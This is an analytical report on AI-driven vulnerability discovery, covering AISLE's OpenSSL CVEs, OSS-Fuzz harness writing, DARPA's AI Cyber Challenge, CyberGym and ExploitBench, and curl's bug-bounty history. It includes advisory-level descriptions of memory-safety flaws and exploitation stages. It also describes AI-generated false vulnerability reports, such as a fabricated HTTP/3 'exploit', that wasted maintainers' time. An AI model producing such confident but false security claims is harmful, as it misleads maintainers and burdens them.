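| CVE-2026-22795 | Low | A malformed PKCS#12 file can crash a program | No |
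| CVE-2026-22796 | Low | A malformed PKCS#7 message can crash a program | No |

AISLE said its system had recommended the fixes OpenSSL used in five cases. Mraz credits those five fixes to AISLE staff, one jointly with Neil Horman of OpenSSL. To write an acceptable patch, the system had to identify the cause of a bug precisely, which would also help someone writing an exploit. The rest of the work, such as following the project's coding conventions, would not help an attacker.

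Fort's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* reports that three of the bugs had been in the code since 1998–2000. One came from SSLeay, OpenSSL's predecessor. The three are probably CVE-2025-68160, CVE-2025-69421 and CVE-2026-22796, because only these affect version 1.0.2, the oldest version that OpenSSL checked. All three are rated Low severity. The two most serious flaws affect only version 3.0 and later, so people had missed them for a few years rather than decades.

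Fort called 12 flaws from one team "a historically unusual concentration", which was partly due to timing. AISLE reported seven of the 12 between 13 and 21 December 2025, and OpenSSL normally holds fixes for Moderate and Low flaws until a scheduled release. OpenSSL received the oldest report on 11 September, more than four months before the public learned of that flaw.

### The severity of CVE-2025-15467

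The most serious of the 12 flaws concerns CMS, a format for signed and encrypted messages that some email systems use. An encrypted CMS message can include an initialisation vector, a short value that the recipient's software needs for decryption. OpenSSL copied this value into a fixed amount of memory without checking its length. An oversized value could overwrite neighbouring memory and crash the program or, if other protections failed, run an attacker's code. The attacker did not need a valid key, because OpenSSL copied the value before checking that the message was authentic.

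A program is at risk only if it reads such messages from untrusted senders, so a web server that uses OpenSSL only to encrypt its connections is not at risk.

OpenSSL rated the flaw High, its second-highest level. NIST, the US standards agency, does not appear to have scored it, although Fort wrote in February that NIST had given it a critical CVSS score of 9.8. The change history in NVD's *CVE-2025-15467*, the flaw's page in NIST's vulnerability database, shows that NIST added a list of affected versions and a link, but no score. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-15467* lists "N/A" for NIST and 9.8 for both Red Hat's own assessment and the CVE entry.

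MITRE's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026) now lists a lower score of 8.8, from CISA. Red Hat assumed that an attack required no user action, whereas CISA assumes that a user must do something, such as open a message. The new score is in the CVSS "high" range, so the labels now agree.

OpenSSL does not use CVSS because, in its view, the system does not fully account for how likely a configuration is to be affected. It reserves its Critical level for flaws that attackers can probably exploit in common configurations. As a result, OpenSSL's ratings can differ from CVSS scores by much more than they did for CVE-2025-15467. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that OpenSSL rated another of AISLE's finds, CVE-2026-28386, as Low, although its CVSS score was 9.1. A count of "critical" AI finds based on CVSS would include this flaw, even though OpenSSL places it in its lowest category.

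AISLE's report also missed a second type of CMS message that triggered the same overflow. Jan Lübbe of the engineering company Pengutronix told OpenSSL about it in February 2026, and OpenSSL corrected its advisory. By then, other people had published exploit code. CISA's assessment in March recorded a demonstration exploit but no use in attacks.

### How closely people had examined the code

None of the 12 flaws affects BoringSSL, a version of OpenSSL that Google split off and maintains separately. Sceptics have taken this as a sign that OpenSSL is an easier target than its reputation suggests. BoringSSL (2026) explains that OpenSSL's developers introduced eight of the flaws after the split, and that Google had removed the faulty code behind the other four when it created BoringSSL. The eight include CVE-2026-22796. If that is one of the three oldest bugs, its inclusion conflicts with AISLE's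 dating.

The objection has some merit, because the flaws were in newer additions to OpenSSL or in features that Google had considered dispensable. None of the flaws AISLE found in January were in code that OpenSSL and BoringSSL still share. The 18 flaws OpenSSL announced in June 2026 also support the objection, since none of them affected BoringSSL, according to its *OpenSSL Advisory* (2026). Google's engineers had identified one parser as especially risky when they started BoringSSL, and a limit they added in 2017 prevented one of the June flaws.

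An attacker can still exploit a flaw in a less examined part of a program. Many organisations run OpenSSL, including its less common features, and BoringSSL's immunity does not protect them. The comparison suggests that the bugs were easier to find than they seemed, but they are no less useful to an attacker.

Because earlier credits were scarce, finding flaws in OpenSSL also looked harder than it was. Fort cited the four CVEs of 2025 as evidence that it was "extraordinarily difficult". In 2026 OpenSSL fixed 12 flaws in January, seven in April and 18 in June. *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL* (Kovacs, 2026) reports about a dozen more fixes in September, and *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (Linuxiac, 2026) reports another 16 on 1 December, for a total of about 65 in five releases. Most of these bugs must already have been there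 in 2025, when few people were searching with tools that could find them. An OpenSSL credit was therefore a more distinctive achievement in 2025 than at the end of 2026.

AISLE's share of the credits fell as other finders arrived. It found all 12 flaws in January and five of the seven in April. Daily Security Review reported in *OpenSSL Patches 16 Flaws Including Heap Use-After-Free RCE Risk* that the most serious flaw in June was credited to the cryptographer Thai Duong and Anthropic Research. In November, OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5* listed eight new flaws, all rated Low severity, and credited none to AISLE.

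This does not mean that AISLE's system got worse, because the company was also searching other software, and OpenSSL's developers had begun to use AISLE's analyser to check proposed changes. A bug caught at that stage never reaches a release or receives a CVE number, so AISLE will receive fewer credits as the analyser catches more bugs this way. AISLE counted six such finds in January.

### From these credits to attack skill

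AISLE had found 20 OpenSSL flaws by April, of which OpenSSL rated one High, three Moderate and 16 Low. Mraz mentions possible code execution for only two of the 12 January flaws, and six of the 12 can at most crash a program or use up its memory. An attacker could use a crash to disrupt a service, but not to steal data or take control of a computer.

Most of AISLE's credits are therefore weak evidence of its ability to break into systems. CVE-2025-15467 is stronger evidence, because an attacker might exploit it remotely without a key. Attackers can also read OpenSSL's source code, so they could run the same kind of search, but they would still need a reliable exploit and a victim whose software reads these messages.

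It is also unclear how much of the search the AI did alone. AISLE attributed the January finds to its "autonomous analyzer" on its blog, but said in a press release the same day that its researchers had "used AI-driven discovery" (AISLE, 2026). Fort has said that people choose the targets, supervise the system and, on prominent projects, review its reports and fixes. The CVE entry for the most serious flaw names Fort as the reporter and does not mention AI.

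AISLE has not published the cost of the search, the hours its staff spent on it, the projects where it found nothing or the number of reports that OpenSSL rejected. Twelve accepted flaws would be much more impressive out of 15 reports than out of 500. XBOW's record was more informative here because it included the reports that organisations rejected.

AISLE has a commercial reason to present its results favourably. It advertises its OpenSSL discoveries as proof of what its product can do, and in October 2026 it announced that it was joining the AI company Cohere. OpenSSL published the credits, so they are not in doubt, but AISLE's account of them is less dependable. Fort described AISLE as the author of the fix for CVE-2026-28386 and Anthropic only as a second reporter, but OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* names Alex Gaynor of Anthropic as a co-developer.

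Fort's main reply to critics is that maintainers, who have good reason to reject doubtful reports, accepted AISLE's. Fort considers even a Low rating a high bar in OpenSSL. Fort agrees that raw counts are a poor measure and argues for judging the work by how many findings made software safer. OpenSSL's chief technology officer, Tomas Mraz, praised "the high quality of the reports". Mraz later ran AISLE's analyser on a proposed change to OpenSSL's encryption code, and it found six possible problems, including one that could corrupt memory. The security expert Bruce Schneier endorsed Fort's account in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier on Security, 2026).

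These replies rebut the suspicion that AISLE's findings were worthless or mistaken, but they don't show what the searches cost, how many failed, or how much of the work people did.

AISLE's results elsewhere make it unlikely that OpenSSL was a lucky choice. Fort counted more than 100 CVEs that AISLE found between mid-2025 and the first days of 2026 in more than 30 projects other than OpenSSL and the data transfer tool curl. Some were in the Linux kernel. In August 2026 AISLE announced 21 security issues in FFmpeg, six of them with CVE numbers. Later that month it announced six high and critical CVEs in FFmpeg, including a 19-year-old flaw and another with a severity score of 9.8. Google's Big Sleep had searched FFmpeg a year earlier, so a first AI search evidently left some serious bugs.

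In September Fort's company reported 16 CVEs in Wireshark, a program that records and decodes network traffic. Wireshark contains separate code for a very large number of protocols, many of them obscure. As with OpenSSL, the program's popularity is weak evidence that anyone had carefully checked the parts with the bugs.

The April OpenSSL release provides better evidence of what attackers might be able to do. AISLE reported CVE-2026-28386 on 6 January, and Anthropic independently reported it 63 days later. Other teams, including researchers at Tencent, independently found two more of AISLE's five flaws in that release. In the January release, only one of AISLE's 12 flaws was also reported by someone else. The numbers are small, and not all of the other finders have said whether they used AI. But if several teams can find the same flaw within months, an attacker with similar tools could probably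 find it too, and would have no reason to report it.

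## Results from fuzzing projects and the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

AISLE published its successes in OpenSSL but not the projects where it searched and found nothing. Fuzzing projects, competitions and benchmarks usually record unsuccessful searches too, because their organisers choose the software in advance. Sometimes they also know how many flaws the software contains, because they planted them or took them from old bug reports. Their results can therefore show how often an AI system fails as well as succeeds.

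### Language models in OSS-Fuzz

Google has run OSS-Fuzz since 2016 as a free service for open-source projects. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from OSS-Fuzz's records, reports that the service updates its copy of each project daily and fuzzes it continuously. When an input makes a program fail, OSS-Fuzz saves the input, reports the bug to the developers and later reruns the input to check their fix.

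A fuzzer cannot test a software library directly, because a library is a collection of functions for other programs to call. Someone first has to write a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to particular functions. If no harness reaches a piece of code, the fuzzer never tests it, however long it runs.

Google (2023) began using language models to write harnesses so that OSS-Fuzz could reach more code without extra manual work. At first the models drafted a harness and corrected it until it compiled. In January, Google (2024) reported that it had tried this on more than 300 projects and increased code coverage in 160 of them, by up to 29%. The new harnesses had uncovered two vulnerabilities. By November, the models could also run a harness, fix its obvious mistakes and work out what had caused a crash, but people still had to fix the vulnerabilities.

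The November results were much larger. Google (2024) extended coverage in 272 projects by more than 370,000 lines of code and reported 26 new vulnerabilities. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. One vulnerability, CVE-2024-9143, was in OpenSSL and had probably been there for two decades. Google said the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. Another was in a function of cJSON, a JSON-parsing library, that a human-written harness already tested. A harness can run every line of a function and still miss a bug that appears only with certain settings.

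These figures amount to about one vulnerability for every 14,000 lines of newly covered code. The ratio is rough, since the cJSON bug was in a function that people had already fuzzed, but it is a better indication of how difficult the search was than the count of 26 vulnerabilities.

The model wrote the code to reach particular functions, and a conventional fuzzer then found the input that caused the crash. This is good evidence that models could do a skilled programming task, but weaker evidence that they could recognise a vulnerability by reading code, as Big Sleep did in SQLite.

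OSS-Fuzz's overall totals are weak evidence about AI, because nearly all of the service's finds came from ordinary fuzzing. Google said in November 2024 that the service had helped fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities, and *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects* gives 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs by May 2025. A copy of Google's project page lists only 30 bugs from the company's AI harness-writing framework.

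In July 2026 Google began adding AI-written patches to some OSS-Fuzz reports. Kilian and Ingram (2026) write in *From Finding to Fixing* that the service has found "tens of thousands of bugs" since 2016, but they do not say how many came from AI-written harnesses. They argue that fuzzing is still needed because its false-positive rate is close to zero, whereas AI agents that scan code often report nonexistent flaws and cost too much for most projects to run continuously.

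### The rules of the AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, with its health counterpart ARPA-H. Teams had to build systems that found and fixed vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. Nearly 40 systems took part in the semifinal in August 2024, and seven teams went on to the final in 2025.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*, using the organisers' database and the teams' code. The systems ran for about 143 hours, during which the teams could not intervene. Each team had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers planted flaws in real projects such as curl and Wireshark, mostly written by hand and modelled on past vulnerabilities. Writing new flaws made it less likely that the answers were in a model's training data.

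A system had 12 hours to search a whole project in some challenges and six hours to examine a recent set of changes in others. It earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch. It could also earn one point for correctly judging whether a bug report was valid, and up to seven for matching the reports, inputs and patches that belonged to the same flaw. Most of these rewards shrank as the deadline approached, by up to half.

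Wrong submissions reduced a team's score, but only slightly unless they were very common. A team's score on each challenge was multiplied by

**1 − (1 − r)⁴**

where *r* is the share of its submissions that were correct. At 90% accuracy the penalty was negligible, and at 50% it was about 6%. Theori, a team of researchers from the United States and South Korea, lost 16.3 points this way and finished third instead of second.

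### How many planted flaws the systems found

DARPA reports that the systems found 86% of the planted flaws in the final, compared with 37% in the semifinal. At the awards ceremony, the figure for the final was 77%, or 54 flaws out of 70, according to programme manager Andrew Carney's slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. An editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) explains that a later review put the number of planted flaws at 63.

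| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, first announced | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% | 80% |

DARPA did not say which seven flaws it had removed. Zhang and colleagues also count 63, after leaving out five challenges that had no harness and did not affect the score. Those exclusions may account for the difference. A DARPA podcast still gives the total as 70.

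DARPA's article also misstates the patching rate as 68% of the vulnerabilities the teams identified. The teams patched 43 flaws, which is 68% of all 63 planted flaws but 80% of the 54 they found. The semifinal systems had already patched 68% of the flaws they found, so most of the improvement between the two rounds was in finding flaws.

Better AI does not account for all of that improvement. The semifinal used five projects, including the Linux kernel, and a tightly restricted computing environment. For the final, the projects were different, and teams had much larger budgets and had been through three practice rounds. The organisers also supplied harnesses in OSS-Fuzz's standard format, which specified where the systems should feed in their inputs. Both percentages combine every team's finds, so they overstate what any single system achieved.

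Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, together with inputs that triggered them. Two reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 patches it wrote that passed the automatic tests, in some cases because the patch stopped the crash without removing its cause. The competing systems mostly made such mistakes less often, but they still made many.

### What ordinary fuzzing could do

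Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones because nobody had fuzzed them before the competition. Some were also intentionally easy. The organisers meant those in Wireshark, for example, mainly to test patching and the ability to tell similar bugs apart.

Zhang and colleagues measured this by running an ordinary fuzzer, without a language model, on the same challenges. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, or 54%. The competing systems found 54 flaws, including 32 that the fuzzer also found and 22 that it missed.

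| | Planted flaws | Found by ordinary fuzzing | Missed by fuzzing, found by the teams | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| **Total** | **63** | **34** | **22** | **7** |

The teams thus found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing missed, or 76%. This figure is a better measure of what language models added than the headline 86%, and is still impressive. The comparison also favored the fuzzer, which ran only on harnesses known to lead to a flaw, with three attempts of up to six hours each. In the competition, a system had to divide its time among as many as 55 harnesses in one project.

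Some of the 22 flaws required a valid PDF or spreadsheet with particular contents, which a fuzzer is unlikely to produce by chance. Others were behind a layer of compression or a check that the input had to pass, such as matching a text pattern. The models were good at finding these flaws because they could read the code and construct a suitable input. They failed on two curl flaws that required encrypted or otherwise scrambled inputs, because they made mistakes in the calculations. However, 15 of the 22 flaws were in challenges that showed the systems which code had recently changed, so the models had a strong hint about where to look.

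The competition's ranking is less informative than these rates because, like XBOW's first place on HackerOne, it depended heavily on things other than skill at finding vulnerabilities. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through the final, and the winner, Team Atlanta, built most of its lead afterwards. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that only applied basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

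### The cost of a find

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task and compared it with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney's slides define the figure more narrowly, as the cost of one successful submission, which could be an input that triggers a bug, a patch, a judgement on a bug report or a set of matched submissions.

The slides list total spending of $359,000 on computing and language models. At $152 per success, that would pay for about 2,360 successes, so many of them must be submissions about the same flaws. Dividing the total by the 54 planted flaws found gives about $6,600 per flaw. Including the 18 real bugs that DARPA reported lowers the figure to about $5,000, still several times the average HackerOne bounty of $1,090.

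Neither calculation shows what it would cost to run one of these systems. The higher figures cover seven teams searching the same code, while the lower one counts repeated successes. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, reported spending $181 per competition point. Its total, about $40,000 according to Zhang and colleagues, paid for searching the whole set of challenges, or as much of it as the system completed. None of these figures includes the cost of the engineers who spent two years building the systems. That expense may matter less to an attacker now, because the rules required the finalists to publish their code.

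### The real bugs

The systems also found bugs that nobody had planted. DARPA (2024) announced that they found one in the semifinal, in SQLite. For the final, DARPA reported 18 such bugs, six in C projects and 12 in Java projects, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that the security firm Ada Logics reproduced 27.

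Woeste, who works for the non-profit that organised the follow-up, explains that the projects do not regard some of the 27 reproduced bugs as security problems. The Apache POI project, which maintains a library for reading Office documents, tells users to expect any type of error when they process a file, so it does not treat an error caused by a document as a vulnerability. OSS-Fuzz had already found another of the bugs, which the project had not yet fixed.

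Most of the 15 Java bugs in Zhang and colleagues' list made a program run out of memory or exceed its limit on nested function calls. Only two of the ten C bugs were buffer overflows, which might let an attacker run code. These bugs, like most of those AISLE found in OpenSSL, are therefore weak evidence of an ability to break into systems.

The competition's results also include a failure that a list of credits would not show. One challenge consisted of OpenSSL with no planted flaws, and none of the 25 real bugs was in OpenSSL. About a month after DARPA announced the results, AISLE reported the first of the OpenSSL flaws in its January 2026 batch. By AISLE's account, three flaws in the batch dated from 1998–2000, so they were in the code that the competitors searched. The competing systems had at most 12 hours and had to cause a crash through one of the supplied harnesses, which would have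 ruled out some of AISLE's finds. Still, the result shows how much a search's outcome depends on its method and time limit.

After the competition, several teams ran their systems on other software. Woeste lists 25 vulnerabilities that Team Atlanta found in 16 projects and 22 that the team 42-b3yond-6ug found in the Linux kernel and other programs. These real flaws are more relevant to attacks than planted ones. But Woeste does not say how many projects the teams searched without finding any, so their success rate outside the competition is unknown.

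### CyberGym's old and new vulnerabilities

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built CyberGym from 1,507 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 projects and that developers had since fixed. In the main test, an AI agent receives the unfixed code and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that crashes that version but not the fixed one. Any model can attempt the same set of tasks, and its score is the percentage it solves.

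The scores have risen quickly. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that the best combination of model and agent software reproduced 11.9% of the flaws. A later version of their paper gives 22.0% for GPT-5 on a random sample of 300 tasks. In Anthropic's results, reproduced on a page titled *CyberGym*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 83%, each with one attempt per task.

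Some of this rise reflects how much computing the testers allowed. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 scored 7.7%, slightly below the older GPT-4.1, and it reached 22.0% only when the researchers let it reason at length. The tests of Anthropic's later models also used a different set-up from the Berkeley team's. But these differences are unlikely to explain a sevenfold increase.

The benchmark no longer separates the best models well. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, argues that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning for this test. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics of Mythos Preview pointed to GPT-5.5's similar results on a range of cyber benchmarks. Newer models may also have seen the answers, since OSS-Fuzz had disclosed every flaw in the test by April 2025. Wang and colleagues found no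 significant sign of this in the models they checked, but those were all from 2025 or earlier.

The task description gives the flaw's rough location and cause, so a high score also does not mean that a model can find flaws unaided. Without the description, GPT-4.1's success rate was 3.5%. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a harder test since built by the Berkeley group, uses 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects to test the whole process from discovery to patch.

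In CyberGym, some of the inputs that agents wrote for the old flaws also crashed the latest versions of the same programs. The first version of the paper reported 17 unpatched vulnerabilities found this way, of which 15 were zero-days and 2 were already public.

### Comparing a rate with a count

The later version of the paper reports 34 zero-days instead of 15, partly because the researchers searched more widely. They found 25 of the 34 in an additional search, in which they ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 431 projects containing 1,748 programs and asked the models to look for any flaw. The increase is therefore not a direct measure of how much better AI became at finding vulnerabilities.

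The additional search allows a fairer comparison, because both models examined the same programs.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs searched | 1,748 | 1,748 |
| Crashes | 16 | 56 |
| Confirmed zero-days | 7 | 22 |
| **Zero-days per 1,000 programs** | **4.0** | **12.6** |

GPT-5 found about three times as many zero-days per program as GPT-4.1. Its total of 22 would not by itself show whether the model was better or had searched more software, because GPT-4.1, at its own rate, would also have found 22 in about 5,500 similar programs.

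Even this comparison does not completely isolate skill, because GPT-5 ran at its high reasoning setting, and the benchmark results show how much that setting helped. The numbers are also small, and GPT-5 missed three of the seven flaws that GPT-4.1 found. But the rate does rule out the simplest false explanation, which the credit counts in earlier sections usually cannot.

The number of programs is a less useful denominator than the number of flaws. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers could calculate the share of planted flaws that the systems missed. Nobody knows how many flaws the 1,748 programs contained, so a rate of 12.6 per 1,000 programs could mean that GPT-5 found most of them or very few. A count of CVEs would have missed most of the 34 zero-days, since only four had CVE numbers when Wang and colleagues wrote the later version.

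### From a crash to an exploit

OSS-Fuzz, the AI Cyber Challenge and CyberGym all treat a crash, or a similar failure, as proof of a bug. They usually run programs with sanitisers, extra checks that stop a program as soon as it misuses memory. Sanitisers make results easy to verify, but they favour memory errors over flaws such as a missing permission check, which may not cause a crash. The three projects mostly don't cover the web flaws that XBOW and other hackbots report.

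Some crashes are caused by the harness, which may contain a bug of its own or call a library's functions in an order that no real program would use. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes how one of the finalist teams dealt with this in 2026. The team's system wrote 472 harnesses for 58 libraries connected with the Chrome browser. The team reported 30 vulnerabilities and, after checking, discarded another 52 crashes, nearly two-thirds of the total. Developers had confirmed 16 of the 30 by the end of the two-week search.

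A genuine crash is only the first step toward an exploit. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, required systems to attack their opponents' software and defend their own, although the programs were written for the contest. The AI Cyber Challenge used real software but did not have systems attack each other, so its results provide no direct evidence about exploitation.

ExploitBench covers some of what these results leave out by testing how far models can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. When Anthropic ran its models on the test, all of them could trigger the flaws they were given. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards controlling memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage a flaw can do. An attacker with that control would still have to escape the sandbox, which Anthropic describes as the next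 major jump in difficulty.

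## What curl's records show from 2019 to 2026

Competitions and benchmarks give every AI system the same software and the same scoring rules. Ordinary vulnerability reporting seldom does, but the records of curl, a free, open-source program for transferring data over the internet, come fairly close. The software that people search has stayed nearly the same, and a small team of long-standing maintainers has judged the reports since 2019. In most counts of AI credits, both the software and the judges vary. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles contain curl's library, libcurl. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, estimated in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that there are perhaps 30 billion installations.

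### How the bounty worked

curl began paying for vulnerability reports through HackerOne in April 2019. The money came first from donations and later from a sponsor, the Internet Bug Bounty. Stenberg (2024), in *curl bug-bounty stats*, gave the usual awards as roughly $500 for a Low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a Medium one and almost $5,000 for a High one. The scheme had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities when payments stopped in January 2026, and curl's *Project status dashboard* puts the total paid at $101,020.

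The security team, which had seven members in 2024, could confirm a report as a vulnerability, treat it as an ordinary bug or reject it. Of the first 477 reports, 73 were vulnerabilities, 92 were ordinary bugs, 311 were neither and one was still undecided. Only three of the 73 vulnerabilities were rated High, and none were rated Critical.

Most of curl's recent vulnerabilities were thus fairly minor even before AI tools played much part in finding them. Part of the reason is that minor problems are now more likely to be reported and recorded as vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2025), in *more views on curl vulnerabilities*, recalled that twenty years earlier people reported only the most serious problems, and the developers quietly fixed many smaller ones as ordinary bugs.

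### Reports and confirmed vulnerabilities up to January 2026

| Year | Reports on HackerOne | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Share confirmed | Marked as AI slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 97 | 5 | 5% | – |
| 2020 | 60 | 6 | 10% | – |
| 2021 | 74 | 13 | 18% | – |
| 2022 | 81 | 23 | 28% | – |
| 2023 | 102 | 18 | 18% | 2 |
| 2024 | 86 | 11 | 13% | 6 |
| 2025 | 181 | 12 | 7% | 37 |
| 1–25 January 2026 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 4 |

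The counts come from unlabeled columns in curl's dashboard. They are consistent with the totals that Stenberg posted in spring 2025, under the username bagder, in *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*: 520 reports, 78 confirmed vulnerabilities and 11 cases of AI slop.

The share of reports that curl confirms can be low even without AI. In 2019, about three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, curl confirmed only 5% of reports. The share then rose to 28% and had already fallen by more than half before the flood of reports in 2025. Stenberg suggested that people may have found the easiest flaws in the bounty's first five years. He dated the programme's decline to the second half of 2024, when AI slop began to increase.

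In 2025 the number of reports more than doubled, while the number of confirmed vulnerabilities went from 11 to 12, so a smaller share of reports was confirmed.

Obvious slop explains only some of this. Without the 37 reports that curl marked as slop, the share for 2025 would still have been only 8%. Stenberg thought AI had also misled many of the other reporters, in less obvious ways.

### A false report about HTTP/3

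On 4 May 2025 curl received a report of a "novel exploit" in its handling of HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. An HTTP/3 connection carries several flows of data, called streams. According to *open source project curl is sick of users submitting ai slop vulnerabilities* (2025), the reporter claimed that streams could depend on one another in a circle, and that an attacker could exploit this, at worst to run code on someone else's machine.

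The designers of HTTP/3 left out stream dependencies, so the standard has none that could form a circle. Parts of the claim were still plausible, because programs sometimes fail when two tasks wait for each other, and HTTP/2, the previous version, let one stream depend on another.

Someone who knew both versions well might have suspected the mistake within minutes, but could not have safely dismissed the report on that suspicion alone. The reporter might have misnamed a real flaw, or one of the libraries that curl uses for HTTP/3 might have behaved differently from the standard. To rule out these possibilities, a maintainer has to read the relevant code, try to reproduce the attack and question the reporter, who in this case answered questions that nobody had asked.

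Stenberg (2025) had described the problem seven months earlier in *Death by a thousand slops*. The team could usually reject a bad report in a few minutes, but a long and well-written one took much more work to disprove. Stenberg estimated that three or four people spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Even at the lowest figure, the 169 reports that curl did not confirm in 2025 took more than 250 hours, although some of them described ordinary bugs worth fixing.

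After the HTTP/3 report, Stenberg began asking every reporter whether they had used AI and banning those who sent slop. He said that curl had still "not seen a single valid security report done with AI help" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Big Sleep had found its first SQLite flaw seven months earlier, and XBOW announced weeks later that it had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. Anyone who judged AI by the reports curl had received by then would have badly underestimated the best systems.

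### Good finds in the middle of the flood

On 11 August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team submitted the first valid AI-assisted report that curl's maintainers recognised (Stenberg, 2025, *A new breed of analyzers*). In September the researcher Joshua Rogers reported a flaw in a rarely used login method for FTP, an old file-transfer protocol. An attacker could not have reached the flaw because other parts of the same code did not work, so it received no CVE number, and the maintainers removed the feature.

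Rogers had found it with the help of ZeroPath, a commercial AI code analyser, and had more findings. He told the Swedish electronics news site etn.se that he had hesitated to report bugs he could plainly see in the code because he feared ending up in a "hall of shame", presumably the list of slop reports that Stenberg publishes. The many bad reports were therefore probably discouraging some people from submitting good ones.

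Stenberg asked Rogers for the unreviewed list, which contained more than 200 possible problems and led to about 50 fixes. Rogers then sent two more lists, and Stanislav Fort of AISLE sent lists from his company's system. By mid-October the maintainers had reviewed 809 possible issues and confirmed and fixed about 15% of them, or roughly 120, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. ZeroPath counts about 170 fixes from its tool alone.

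Most of these were small mistakes such as mixed-up variables and memory leaks, and none of the first 50 was critical. Stenberg thought the tools had found so many partly because they could read all of curl's source code without compiling it. Older analysers check only the version someone has compiled, and curl can be compiled in many different ways. As in OpenSSL, the AI was often searching code that few people or programs had examined.

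These lists barely affected the yearly figures. The 809 issues cannot all be among the 181 HackerOne reports of 2025, so the dashboard's best-known series omits most of that year's good AI-assisted work on curl.

The contrast was sharpest in December. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, noted that AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. That same week, curl received six reports on HackerOne, including two that were obvious slop and one that described a real vulnerability. Twelve more arrived the next week, and Stenberg, in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, reported that none had proved valid, while some good reports had come by email. The week after that, one of nine was real, according to *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*. Over the three weeks, curl confirmed two of 27 HackerOne reports, or 7%.

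From late 2024 to the end of 2025, the share of reports that were confirmed fell even though the best systems improved. The share is an average over everyone who sends a report. Cheap chatbots had made it easy for inexperienced people to send reports, and there were too few experts with specialised tools to raise the average. The number of reports rose over the same period, but most of the additional ones were false, so the increase did not reflect the skill of the best systems either.

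### The end of payments and the return of good reports

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved them from HackerOne to GitHub. It received only eight in about a month, of which it confirmed one, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 27, 2026*. GitHub proved unsuitable, and on 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without payment, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, announced. New reports arrived immediately.

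In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem and that the share of reports confirmed had returned to 15–16% or slightly more, close to the average for the years up to October 2024. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and by late May the team was receiving more than one a day.

AI use alone cannot explain the improvement, because nearly every reporter was using AI both in April and in December, when only 7% of reports held up. Better tools are a more likely explanation than the end of payments, though that may have discouraged people who were only after the money. When Stenberg asked informally on social media, maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Wireshark and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend, which curl's decision to stop paying could hardly have caused.

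The series therefore reflected progress in AI, but late. Big Sleep found its SQLite flaw in October 2024, and curl's confirmed share did not recover until about a year and a half later, when good tools had become common among bug reporters. The recovery is still informative about the threat from attackers, who Stenberg warned could use the same tools to find these flaws before projects had time to fix them.

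### The Mythos test of May 2026

Anthropic had restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations under Project Glasswing. Stenberg accepted an offer of access for curl, but the access was delayed. Eventually someone else ran the model and sent him the results, which arrived on 6 May. The model had analysed about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

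After several hours of checking, curl's team confirmed one of the five as a vulnerability and rated it Low. Three others described limitations already covered in curl's documentation, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The results also included other bugs, about twenty in all, with hardly any false alarms. Mythos was evidently good at finding bugs but much less reliable at identifying which were security problems.

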